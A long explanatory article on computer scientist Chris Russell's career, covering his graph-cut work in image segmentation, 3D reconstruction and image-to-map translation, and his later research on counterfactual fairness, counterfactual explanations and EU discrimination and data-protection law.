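# Chris Russell's career: from computer vision to AI fairness and policy

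## Who is Chris Russell, and what did he do in computer vision?

Chris Russell is a computer scientist and the Dieter Schwarz Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and its effects on society. He is also a Fellow by Special Election of Exeter College, which he joined in 2023, according to the college's page *Dr Chris Russell*. He began in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, and still publishes on it. Since about 2017 he has also worked on how to explain AI systems' decisions and judge whether they are fair. The bibliography site csauthors.net, on its page *Chris Russell*, lists at least 97 papers from 2007 to 2025, nearly all co-written.

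### Posts

Russell took his doctorate at Oxford Brookes University, which is separate from the University of Oxford, with the thesis *Higher-Order Inference for Vision Problems* (2011). By July of that year he was working under Lourdes Agapito, a specialist in recovering 3D shape from video, whom he thanks in the thesis as his "current supervisor". He later became Reader (a senior British academic rank below professor) in Computer Vision and Machine Learning at the University of Surrey. He was also a Group Leader in Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, and held both affiliations in 2017. In 2019 he became a research affiliate of the Oxford Internet Institute. His last employer before Oxford was Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. He took up his present post, funded by the Dieter Schwarz Foundation,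 on 1 September 2023, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (2023).

Russell's official Oxford Internet Institute biography omits his years with Agapito and gives no dates for Surrey, the Turing Institute or Amazon. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Queen Mary and University College London among his former affiliations under *Chris Russell 0001*, also without years. Papers show that he and Agapito were at University College London in 2015 and that he was at Amazon by May 2022, but the exact start and end dates of these posts remain unknown.

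### Some terms

A classifier is a program, usually trained on examples, that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. One classifier might mark a patch of a photograph as road; another might score a loan applicant's risk of default. Many modern classifiers are black boxes, which means people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot read or understand their inner workings. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Black boxes and protected attributes matter much more in scoring loan applicants than in labeling photographs of roads, so they belong mostly to Russell's later work.

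His early work is about cost functions, formulas that give each possible answer a number so that the best answer has the lowest number. Finding the answer that minimises a cost function is a separate problem from writing a good one, and is often much harder.

### Labelling pixels at the lowest cost

Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of thing it shows, such as road or car. In *Higher-Order Inference for Vision Problems*, Russell takes the cost function as given and asks how to find the labelling that minimises it. The standard cost function of the time had two parts:

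$$C(x)=\sum_i \psi_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)}\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the label of pixel $i$. The terms $\psi_i$ come from a classifier that uses the colour and texture around the pixel, and they are low for labels that fit. The terms $\psi_{ij}$ add a penalty when two neighbouring pixels take different labels.

Suppose three pixels in a row must each be labelled road or car, and the best labelling is the one with the lowest total penalty. The left and right pixels each have a penalty of 0 for road and 3 for car, while the middle pixel has a penalty of 2 for road and 1 for car. With only these penalties, the best labelling is road, car, road, with a total of 1. Now suppose each pair of neighbouring pixels with different labels adds a penalty of 1. Road, car, road has two such pairs, so its total rises to 3, while all road has none and stays at 2. All road is now the best labelling, so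 the lone car pixel in the middle of a road disappears, which is usually the desired result.

With three pixels and two labels there are eight labellings to compare. A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels has too many labellings to compare one by one, but a graph cut can find the lowest-cost one efficiently when the cost function has a suitable form. The method treats each pixel as a junction in a network of pipes between a "road" terminal and a "car" terminal. The pipe from the road terminal to a pixel has a capacity equal to the cost of calling that pixel car, and the pipe from the pixel to the car terminal has a capacity equal to the cost of calling it road. Pipes between neighbouring pixels have capacity 1. Cutting the network in two separates the terminals and gives each pixel the label of the terminal on its side. The total capacity of the cut pipes is the cost of that labelling.

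The weight of the minimum cut always equals the largest flow that the network can carry, and fast algorithms compute that flow. In the example, the largest flow is 2, which matches the total penalty for labelling every pixel as road. One unit goes straight through the middle pixel, and another reaches it through a neighbour.

This finds the true minimum when there are two labels and disagreement between neighbours is penalised at least as much as agreement. With three or more labels the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the minimum. Vision researchers therefore used approximations such as α-expansion. It picks one label, say grass, and lets every pixel either keep its current label or switch to grass. Each pixel has only two options, so a graph cut can find the best set of switches. The algorithm then moves on to the next label, and stops when a full pass through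 the labels no longer lowers the total penalty. Yuri Boykov and colleagues had shown in 2001 that, if every pair of different labels carries the same penalty, the result's total penalty is at most twice the minimum.

### Penalties over whole regions

Neighbour penalties remove stray pixels, but they cannot represent the assumption that a whole patch of the image belongs to one object. Some researchers first grouped similar pixels into patches, called super-pixels, and then gave each patch a single label. If a patch included parts of both a car and the road, no later step could correct the error. Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues proposed a softer approach, a penalty that grows with the number of pixels that differ from the patch's main label, up to a maximum.

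Such a penalty depends on all the labels in the patch at once, but a pipe joins only two junctions, so there is no obvious way to build a penalty on 30,000 pixels out of pipes. General-purpose linear programming (optimisation subject to linear constraints) can handle these penalties in principle, but in Russell's comparisons it ran out of memory on anything larger than about 20 by 20 pixels.

Russell's solution was to add one extra variable for each patch. This variable can take any of the ordinary labels or a special "free" label. If it is set to road, every pixel in the patch that is not road adds a small penalty. If it is set to free, the patch incurs the maximum penalty once and its pixels can take any labels. Suppose a patch has ten pixels, each pixel that differs from the patch's label adds 1, and the maximum is 3. With nine road pixels and one car pixel, road gives the lowest penalty,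 1. With six road pixels and four car pixels, free gives the lowest penalty, 3 instead of 4. Minimising over the extra variable therefore gives the original region penalty, but each term now involves at most two variables. Patches can also have neighbours and larger patches above them, which makes a hierarchy.

α-expansion needs penalties that behave like distances. They must be the same in both directions, zero only between equal labels, and never larger than the combined penalty of going through a third label. The free label violates this, because a road pixel in a free patch has no penalty even though the two labels differ. Russell set the penalty for any pairing with the free label to half the usual amount and subtracted the same half from the patch variable's own penalty. This made the penalties meet α-expansion's requirements without changing the total for any labelling.

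α-expansion is guaranteed to find a labelling whose energy, the quantity it minimises, is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible. In general, that multiple is twice the ratio of the largest penalty to the smallest. Full penalties are twice the half penalties, so the ratio is 2 and the multiple is 4, however large the patches are, provided that ordinary neighbour penalties are equal for all unlike labels. In an earlier bound by Stephen Gould and colleagues, the multiple was twice the number of pixels in the largest patch, or 60,000 for a patch of 30,000 pixels. The newer result first appeared in 2010 in *Exact and Approximate Inference in Associative Hierarchical Networks using Graph Cuts*, by Russell, Ladicky and colleagues.

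A factor of 4 is still loose, since a labelling at four times the minimum cost could be very bad, and the bound doesn't measure whether the labels are right. The case for the method therefore depends a good deal on experiment. Russell compared seven algorithms on 295 test images from a standard collection, with about 70,000 pixels per image and up to 30,000 variables in a patch. The best was a new variant of α-expansion in which each variable may also switch to the free label. It reached the lowest cost found by any of the seven on 265 images, in an average of 6.1 seconds. Plain α-expansion with the rewritten costs did so on 109 images, but its costs averaged only 0.2% above the best found. Tree-reweighted message passing, an established alternative, matched the best on 12 images and took 500 seconds.

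The hierarchical model labelled 86% of pixels correctly on that collection, compared with 81% for a model of pixels alone and 75% for a model of patches alone. Those figures come from the part of the thesis that describes earlier joint papers. The longer journal version, *Associative Hierarchical Random Fields*, compares the model to a jigsaw solver that picks the best pieces from several overlapping ways of dividing up the image.

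### Which objects belong together, and who had which idea

Another chapter adds a penalty that depends on the set of labels appearing anywhere in the image. Cows and crocodiles rarely appear in the same photograph, so a labelling that includes both should get a higher penalty. Russell wanted the penalty to ignore size, since a polar bear in a street is equally surprising whether it fills ten pixels or ten thousand. Earlier methods summed penalties over pairs of pixels, so their results depended on size. The new penalty never falls when a label is added to the set, which makes it possible to keep using graph cuts. Accuracy on the same image collection rose only from 86% to 87% of pixels, while the average running time rose from 5.1 to 16.1 seconds. Russell conceded that improvements on the data of the day were slight, but expected the idea to matter more once systems had to distinguish thousands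 of classes instead of twenty.

The last main chapter is about which region costs graph cuts can handle. When the extra variables are set to minimise the cost, turning on more of the original variables can never switch an extra variable off. This leaves far fewer kinds of extra variable to consider. For a cost on four two-valued variables, the limit falls from 65,536 to 168. Russell and his co-authors then reduced the number of extra variables needed to 2, compared with about 30 in existing methods.

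Philip Torr supervised Russell's doctorate, and Kohli and Lubor Ladicky were also doctoral students in Torr's research group, Torr Vision. Russell is unusually specific about which work in his thesis was his own. He asks readers to treat the first two chapters as background, not as his contribution. He recalls that Ladicky first proposed a nested graph cut for the region penalties but "was unsure what cost function it optimised". Russell then supplied the pairwise formulation, which led to the bounds. Ladicky also came up with the graph construction for the co-occurrence costs, while Russell worked out which cost functions it could solve and proposed other ways of minimising them. Russell claims only the general formulation in the last chapter as entirely his own.

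Two of the group's papers, both with Ladicky as first author, won best-paper awards in 2010. *Graph Cut based Inference with Co-occurrence Statistics*, by Ladicky, Russell, Kohli and Torr, won at the European Conference on Computer Vision. *Joint Optimisation for Object Class Segmentation and Dense Stereo Reconstruction*, which labelled pixels and estimated their distances together, won at the British Machine Vision Conference. Ladicky and Russell wrote it with Paul Sturgess, Torr and three others.

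Neural networks trained directly on labelled images, first convolutional networks and later transformers, have since replaced hand-built cost functions as the main approach to segmentation. Russell's later papers also use neural networks.

### Shapes that bend

With Agapito, Russell turned from labelling images to recovering the 3D shapes behind them. A moving camera sees a rigid scene from many angles, so its shape can largely be worked out from geometry. But a face or a flapping cloth changes shape slightly from frame to frame, and the same image could come from many combinations of shape and movement, so recovering the shape requires a further assumption. This problem is called non-rigid structure from motion (NRSfM). The first papers, from 2011, stayed close to the methods of Russell's thesis. One of them was *Energy based Multiple Model fitting for NRSfM*, by Russell, João Fayad and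 Agapito, where "energy" means a cost function.

By 2015 the aim was to reconstruct a detailed moving surface from one ordinary video camera. In *Direct, Dense, and Deformable*, Yu, Russell and colleagues (2015) pointed out that systems that reconstructed deforming objects in this detail typically needed several cameras or a depth sensor, or worked only for particular kinds of shape. Their method starts from a template, a 3D model of the object, and bends it to fit the pixels of each frame.

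*Better Together* (2017), a paper with Agapito and others first presented in 2016, added shading as a clue, because the way light falls off across a surface reveals folds and wrinkles that tracking alone misses. The experiments supported estimating movement and shading together, since this gave finer detail and tracking movement without shading led to systematic errors. The paper acknowledges that the Turing Institute partly funded Russell. In *Lifting from the Deep* (2017), Russell, Denis Tome and Agapito used a convolutional network to estimate a person's 3D pose from a single photograph.

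### Translating images into maps

Russell's best-known later vision paper, *Translating images into maps* (Saha, Mendez and colleagues, 2022), came from his time at Amazon, in collaboration with Surrey. It aimed to turn the view from a car's camera into an overhead map showing road, pavement, vehicles and pedestrians, which a self-driving car needs to decide where it can go. The paper won the overall outstanding-paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA); Oxford's biographies call it the best paper award.

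The method relies on each vertical column of pixels in the image corresponding to one straight ray on the map, running outward from the camera. Pixels low in the column usually show things near the car, and higher pixels show things further off. In his Amazon Science account, *Paper on translating images into maps wins ICRA best-paper award*, Russell compares this to translating a sentence, where one sequence is turned into another with a similar but not identical order. The researchers could therefore use a transformer, the type of neural network then standard in machine translation.

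A convolutional network first summarises what surrounds each pixel, because a single black pixel might be asphalt, a tyre or a shoe. For each position along the ray, the transformer then scores every element of the image column for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the elements. A second step of the same kind compares positions along the ray with one another, so that objects have coherent shapes. The system joins the rays into a map, and another convolutional network labels its cells. Restricting attention to one column at a time also reduces the training data needed, because any pixel in a whole image might be relevant to any other, and a transformer needs a great many examples to learn which ones are.

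*Translating Images into Maps (Extended Abstract)*, by Saha, Mendez and colleagues, reports results as overlap scores, which divide the area where the predicted and true regions coincide by the total area covered by either. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the single-image system averaged 25.0% across 14 classes. The best earlier single-image method in the comparison, also by Saha and colleagues, had reached 21.8%, so the relative gain was about 15%. On Argoverse, a second dataset, the average rose from 17.0% to 22.6%. Using four successive video frames raised the nuScenes average only slightly, to 25.7%.

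The single-image system's scores varied widely by category. On nuScenes it scored 72.6% for drivable road surface but 8.7% for pedestrians, and on Argoverse it did worse on pedestrians than the older system it beat overall (5.7% against 7.4%). It was weakest on small and distant objects. The same four researchers addressed this weakness the same year in *The Pedestrian Next to the Lamppost* (Saha, Mendez and colleagues, 2022). They used objects' relative positions to place them on the map, and reported a 50% relative improvement for objects on nuScenes.

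These were the best results of 2022, and others soon built on the idea. *Epipolar Attention Field Transformers for Bird's Eye View Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites the maps paper alongside many other transformer systems for the same task. Russell later published work on estimating depth from a single camera, including a 2023 paper on learning to reconstruct scenes from "slow television", a genre of long, uneventful footage of journeys and landscapes.

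## How did he come to work on explanation and fairness at the Alan Turing Institute?

Russell published his first papers on fairness and explanation in 2017, while he held posts at both the University of Surrey and the Alan Turing Institute. He seems to have come to the subject from computer vision through his co-authors, who all had Turing affiliations. He wrote the fairness paper with Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva, who worked at the Turing alongside or before posts at other universities. He wrote the explanation paper with Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, and Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, who were both at the Oxford Internet Institute.

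Russell's Surrey post was in the Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing. His group at the Turing worked in Safe and Ethical AI, which Adrian Weller heads, according to the University of Cambridge. The fairness paper thanks Weller for his comments.

Russell also worked on IceNet, a neural-network system that forecasts Arctic sea ice up to six months ahead. Tom Andersson, Russell and others described it in *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning* (2021). The British Antarctic Survey, the United Kingdom's polar research institute, led the project with the Turing. Russell's official biography says he forecast Arctic melt with the "British Antarctic Foundation", evidently a mistake for the Survey.

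### A causal definition of fairness

A lender that trains a classifier on past decisions risks copying the prejudice in those decisions. Deleting protected attributes such as race from the data may not prevent this, because other data, such as an address, may carry the same information. Some definitions of fairness therefore compare groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same rate of favourable predictions in every group.

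Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined fairness for individuals instead. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changed to match. In symbols:

$$P(\hat Y_{a}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a'}=y\mid x,a)$$

Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute $A$, $x$ is their other recorded data, and $\hat Y$ is the prediction, whose subscript shows the attribute value it assumes. The left side is the probability that this person receives prediction $y$, and the right side is the probability that they would have received it if their attribute had been $a'$. These probabilities must be equal for every possible prediction and every value of the attribute.

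Computing the right side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each recorded fact arises from other facts and from unmeasured background factors $U$. The calculation first infers the person's background factors from their data, then changes the attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge them, even if it doesn't use race.

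In a simple example, deleting race from the data creates the unfairness. Let a driver's taste for red be $X=A+U$, where $U$ is aggression and $A$ is 1 for the racial group that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else. Two drivers with the same aggression, $U=1$, but from different groups have tastes of 2 and 1. An insurer that knows only $X$ charges the first driver more. If it also knows $A$, it can subtract $A$ from $X$, find an aggression of 1 for both drivers and charge them the same. Kusner and colleagues showed that ordinary linear regression on race and colour together makes this correction automatically.

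A second example concerns the outcome a system learns to predict. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they make more arrests there, even if residents break the law no more often than people elsewhere. A system that predicts arrests will then rate those neighbourhoods as more dangerous. Comparing error rates among people with and without arrest records does not help, because the records are skewed.

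### The law-school test

The most direct way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from information that the protected attribute does not influence. The researchers tried this on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law-school entrance exam, the LSAT.

They believed that race and sex had influenced both the GPA and the LSAT score, so they could use neither directly. Instead, they built two fair predictors from inferred quantities. "Fair K" estimates the student's knowledge, a hidden variable that affects all the grades and scores but is independent of race and sex. "Fair Add" predicts each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then keeps only the difference between each real figure and its prediction. For a student whose GPA is 0.3 higher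 than predicted, the final calculation uses 0.3 in place of the GPA.

| Predictor | Information used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large ones. It was about 5% higher for Fair Add than for the full predictor, and about 6% higher for Fair K. Including race made the insurer's predictions fair, but it did not make the full predictor fair, because the researchers assumed that race also affects the outcome, first-year grades.

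To check the two ordinary predictors, the researchers used their own causal model to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, but shifted the unaware predictor's less. Changing sex made little difference because the model contained only a weak link between sex and the scores. These results depend on the causal model being right, which the simulation can't establish. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that many different sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable would not settle which set is true. In a companion paper from the same year, *When Worlds Collide*, Russell and the same three co-authors looked for predictions that are approximately fair under several competing causal models at once.

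### Is it just equal acceptance rates?

Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023) that causal modelling adds little. They claimed that every counterfactually fair predictor accepts groups at equal rates, and that a trivial change makes any predictor with equal rates counterfactually fair. The first claim is easy to see in simple models. If a prediction depends only on background factors that are distributed the same way in every group, the acceptance rates must match.

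Silva replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the equivalence does not hold. Suppose that $U$ is 0 for half of each group and 1 for the other half, and that a lender accepts applicants whose $U$ equals their $A$. Half of each group gets a loan, so the rates are equal, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. Repairing this rule requires a causal assumption about which applicants in one group correspond to which in the other. A counterfactually fair rule can also produce different rates if the background factors differ between groups for reasons other than the attribute itself. In the simple models that people often use, though, a counterfactually fair predictor will usually have equal rates.

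Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raised a more basic doubt in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They argued that we often cannot imagine changing a social category such as race while keeping the rest of the person fixed, so statements about what would have happened to "the same person" of another race may be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They treated a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. They also pointed to experiments that randomise the names on job applications. That defence seems stronger for hiring than for the law-school model, which has to estimate what a student's grades would have been if they had lived as a member of another race. The experiments with names only change how an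 employer perceives an applicant's race.

### The smallest change that would alter a decision

Wachter and Mittelstadt began working on explanation through European data protection law. Earlier in 2017, they and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. With Russell, they proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give even without such a right.

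*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 whom the lender refuses, explaining that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns that income mattered, can object if the recorded figure is wrong, and knows what to aim for next time. Nobody has to understand the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and the lender does not have to publish its algorithm.

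Finding such an explanation means minimising a cost function, as in Russell's thesis, but over one person's data instead of the labels of pixels:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's real data, $x'$ is the altered version, $f$ is the classifier and $y'$ is the desired score. The first term penalizes missing that score, and $d$ penalizes moving away from the real data. The search finds the best $x'$ it can for a given $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. Because a search can get stuck at a poor answer, it was repeated from several random starting points. The different answers can also serve as alternative explanations.

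Much depends on the choice of distance. The authors recommended

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far people typically are from the median on feature $k$. Changing a feature by a given amount therefore costs less if people vary widely on it. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, also tends to concentrate the change in a few features and so produces shorter explanations.

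The authors showed the effect of this choice with a small neural network trained on the law-school data, which scored an average student at 0. One black student, with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.0, received −0.77. Using plain squared differences, the search found that the student would score 0 if they were white and had an LSAT score of 28.9 and a GPA of 5.3, although American GPAs normally stop at 4. With the recommended distance, it found that the student would score 0 with the same GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 33.5, but again only if they were white.

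With squared differences, the first answer is at a distance of $2.0^2+0.9^2+1^2=5.81$ from the real student and the second at $5.5^2+1^2=31.25$, so the answer with the impossible GPA looks much closer. If the typical deviations were, for illustration, 0.3 for GPA and 4 for the LSAT, dividing each difference by its typical deviation would put the first answer at $2.0/0.3+0.9/4\approx6.9$ and the second at $5.5/4\approx1.4$, making the LSAT answer closer. These figures leave out race, which changes equally in both answers. For another student, the squared distance had produced a GPA of −1.6.

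Race needed separate treatment because the data recorded it as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned meaningless values such as −0.3. Race was therefore fixed at each of the two values in turn, and the closer answer was kept.

With the recommended distance, the explanations for both black students in the sample included a change of race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. The explanations for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network had scored them. A counterfactual explanation can therefore show that a system uses a protected attribute, but one that omits the attribute does not prove that the system ignores it. Wachter and colleagues thought that statistics on many decisions were a better way to find systematic bias, an approach they later took in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*.

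### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The two 2017 papers use the word "counterfactual" for nearly opposite procedures. Testing for counterfactual fairness involves changing a protected attribute, tracing the effects through a causal model and checking that the decision stays the same. To find a counterfactual explanation, one starts with a different decision and searches for the smallest change in the inputs that would produce it. This method needs no causal model and treats each input as if it could change alone.

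That makes explanations much easier to compute, but also easier to misread. The authors ran a second test on a dataset about diabetes risk in women of Pima (Native American) heritage. One explanation was that a woman's score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3. This correctly describes the classifier but is no guide to treatment, since anything that changed her insulin might also change her glucose or weight. The authors argued that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain, and that people can use simple explanations to check their data for mistakes.

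A single explanation may also be useless to the person who gets it, for example if it names something they cannot change, so the 2017 paper suggested giving several different ones. Russell developed this idea in a solo paper, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), which also dealt with impossible values like the fractional races. Credit records often mix ordinary numbers with special codes. A column might hold the months since a missed payment, but use −7 for people who have never missed one. A search that moves in small steps could return −3, which means nothing. Russell used integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables can take only whole-number values, to guarantee a valid number or code. He added restrictions that forced each new explanation to differ from the earlier ones. To get this reliability, he limited the method to linear classifiers,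 which add up weighted inputs, and gave up the neural networks covered in the 2017 paper.

### The same search fools image classifiers

Computer vision researchers already used this kind of search to find adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, that make a classifier assign it to a different class. DeepFool, a well-known method, looks for the smallest such change. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and noted that many of the optimisation techniques can be used directly to find counterfactuals.

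The results look so different partly because adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many pixels, while a useful explanation changes a few facts noticeably. The altered pictures also seem to fall just outside the range of real photographs, much as a GPA of 5.3 falls outside the range of real students' grades. The authors concluded that an explanation must describe a case that is possible as well as close, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure this reliably for images.

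The Oxford Internet Institute says that official GDPR guidelines cite Russell's work with Wachter and Mittelstadt, and that the work is part of the What-If Tool, Google's software for examining trained models. The tool's counterfactual feature is simpler than the method in the paper. A user picks a case, and the tool shows the most similar case in the dataset that received a different prediction. This avoids describing people who couldn't exist, but the nearest real person may differ from the one chosen in many ways at once.

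### Is there a right to an explanation?

Wachter and colleagues stated that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its introductory text, which is not legally binding. Article 15, which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general overview of a system, not to the reasons for one person's result.

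The EU's highest court has since read it differently. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated assessment worked and of its result. The paper's claim is therefore wrong as a statement of current EU law.

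The paper's practical proposal fared better. The judges ruled that providing a complex formula was not enough, because people could not understand it. They added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But they also required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A single statement that a higher income would have changed the result might not do that, and Wachter and colleagues had written that counterfactual explanations are not meant to convey a system's logic.

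Companies also can no longer refuse simply by citing trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

The right remains narrow, as the 2017 paper had warned. It covers only decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Since a 2023 judgment, a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases against SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, back to a lower court in Dresden. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated and weighed each type of data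 if a score decided whether someone got a contract. The judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Wachter and colleagues had wanted companies to explain every automated decision, favourable or not, without these conditions.

In February 2026 the United Kingdom diverged from the EU when its version of the GDPR began to permit most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The EU's GDPR may change too. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026 on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, ahead of negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission.

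## How did his work on discrimination law reach Amazon, and what did he study there?

Russell's next large project with Wachter and Mittelstadt was about discrimination. Computer scientists had proposed many formulas for fairness, mostly with American law in mind, and the three wanted to know how well these formulas matched European law. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), they concluded that no formula could replace a judge, but that one statistic could give judges better evidence. Amazon added that statistic to a product before the end of the year, and Russell was working for the company by March 2021.

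### What a claimant has to prove

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when an employer advertises that it will not hire immigrants. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Excluding part-time workers from a pension scheme can have this effect if most part-time workers are women. Wachter and colleagues expected automated systems to discriminate mostly indirectly, because the law restricts the use of sensitive data and AI is good at finding stand-ins for it.

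A claimant must show that a harm has happened or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with how others in a similar situation fare. The burden of proof then moves to the accused organisation, which can show that the protected attribute had nothing to do with the difference or defend the rule as a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

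Nearly every step requires a decision that the legislation leaves open, such as whom to count. The Court of Justice once rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. When a multinational company advertises a job online, the relevant population might be everyone who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants.

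Another question is how large a difference has to be. Judges have mostly used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". The Court has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, and one of its advisers thought 60% would probably not be enough. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In that case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the Court considered the gap too small. A smaller gap may be enough if it has lasted for many years.

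The Court sometimes decides without statistics, as it did when it recognised that a German rule disadvantaged women by favouring job applicants who had done military service, which only men had to do.

### Why not write the rules into software?

A programmer could encode the answer from any one of these cases, but it might be wrong for the next. Wachter and colleagues did not think this was a defect in the law, because the directives are general so that national courts can take account of local history and politics. They thought only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to decide how much inequality is too much. A company that fixes a threshold in its software makes that decision itself, and it can choose whichever formula makes its system look best.

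But they also thought that judges could no longer rely on common sense. Unlike someone who loses a promotion and can usually see who got it, a person who is never shown a job advertisement by an algorithm has no one to compare themselves with and may never complain. Judges know that part-time work is linked to sex, but have no such intuition about browsing histories. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted automated systems to produce standard statistics as an "early warning system", and judges to decide what the figures mean.

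The statistical test that courts often used first needed fixing. Let $D$ be a protected group's share of the people a rule disadvantages, and $A$ its share of the people who benefit. In many cases judges had in effect asked whether the group made up more than half of those disadvantaged and less than half of those who benefited, or $D>50\%>A$. This test works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees and disadvantages all 10 black employees. It could pass the test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees. A ban on beards would pass too, although it excludes observant Sikhs, because Sikhs are only about 2% of British men with facial hair.

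The alternative, called demographic disparity, is to check whether $D>A$. The company would then have to disadvantage all 100 white employees before the difference disappeared. This test is close to what the Court called the "best approach" in *Seymour-Smith*, which was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the requirement. The Court has often not followed that approach.

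### Conditional demographic disparity

A simple comparison of groups can mislead when they apply for different things. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply to a university's Department A, which accepts 80% of its applicants, while 80 women and 20 men apply to Department B, which accepts 20%.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
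| Department B | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 68 | 32 |

Women are 68% of rejected applicants and 32% of accepted applicants, a disparity of 0.36. Yet each department accepts men and women at the same rate. Women are 20% of both accepted and rejected applicants in department A, and 80% of both in department B. The overall disparity exists only because most women applied to department B, which rejects most applicants. This effect is known as Simpson's paradox.

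Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) takes this into account. It is the group's share of rejections minus its share of acceptances, computed within subgroups and averaged by subgroup size:

$$\mathrm{CDD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,(D_i-A_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of applicants in subgroup $i$ and $n$ is the total. In the example both departments have a difference of 0, so the CDD is $(100\times0+100\times0)/200=0$.

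The example is based on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. In published data for six departments, women were 46% of the rejected and 32% of the admitted. When Wachter and colleagues averaged by department, women's shares were 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted, giving a CDD of −0.02, which slightly favours women.

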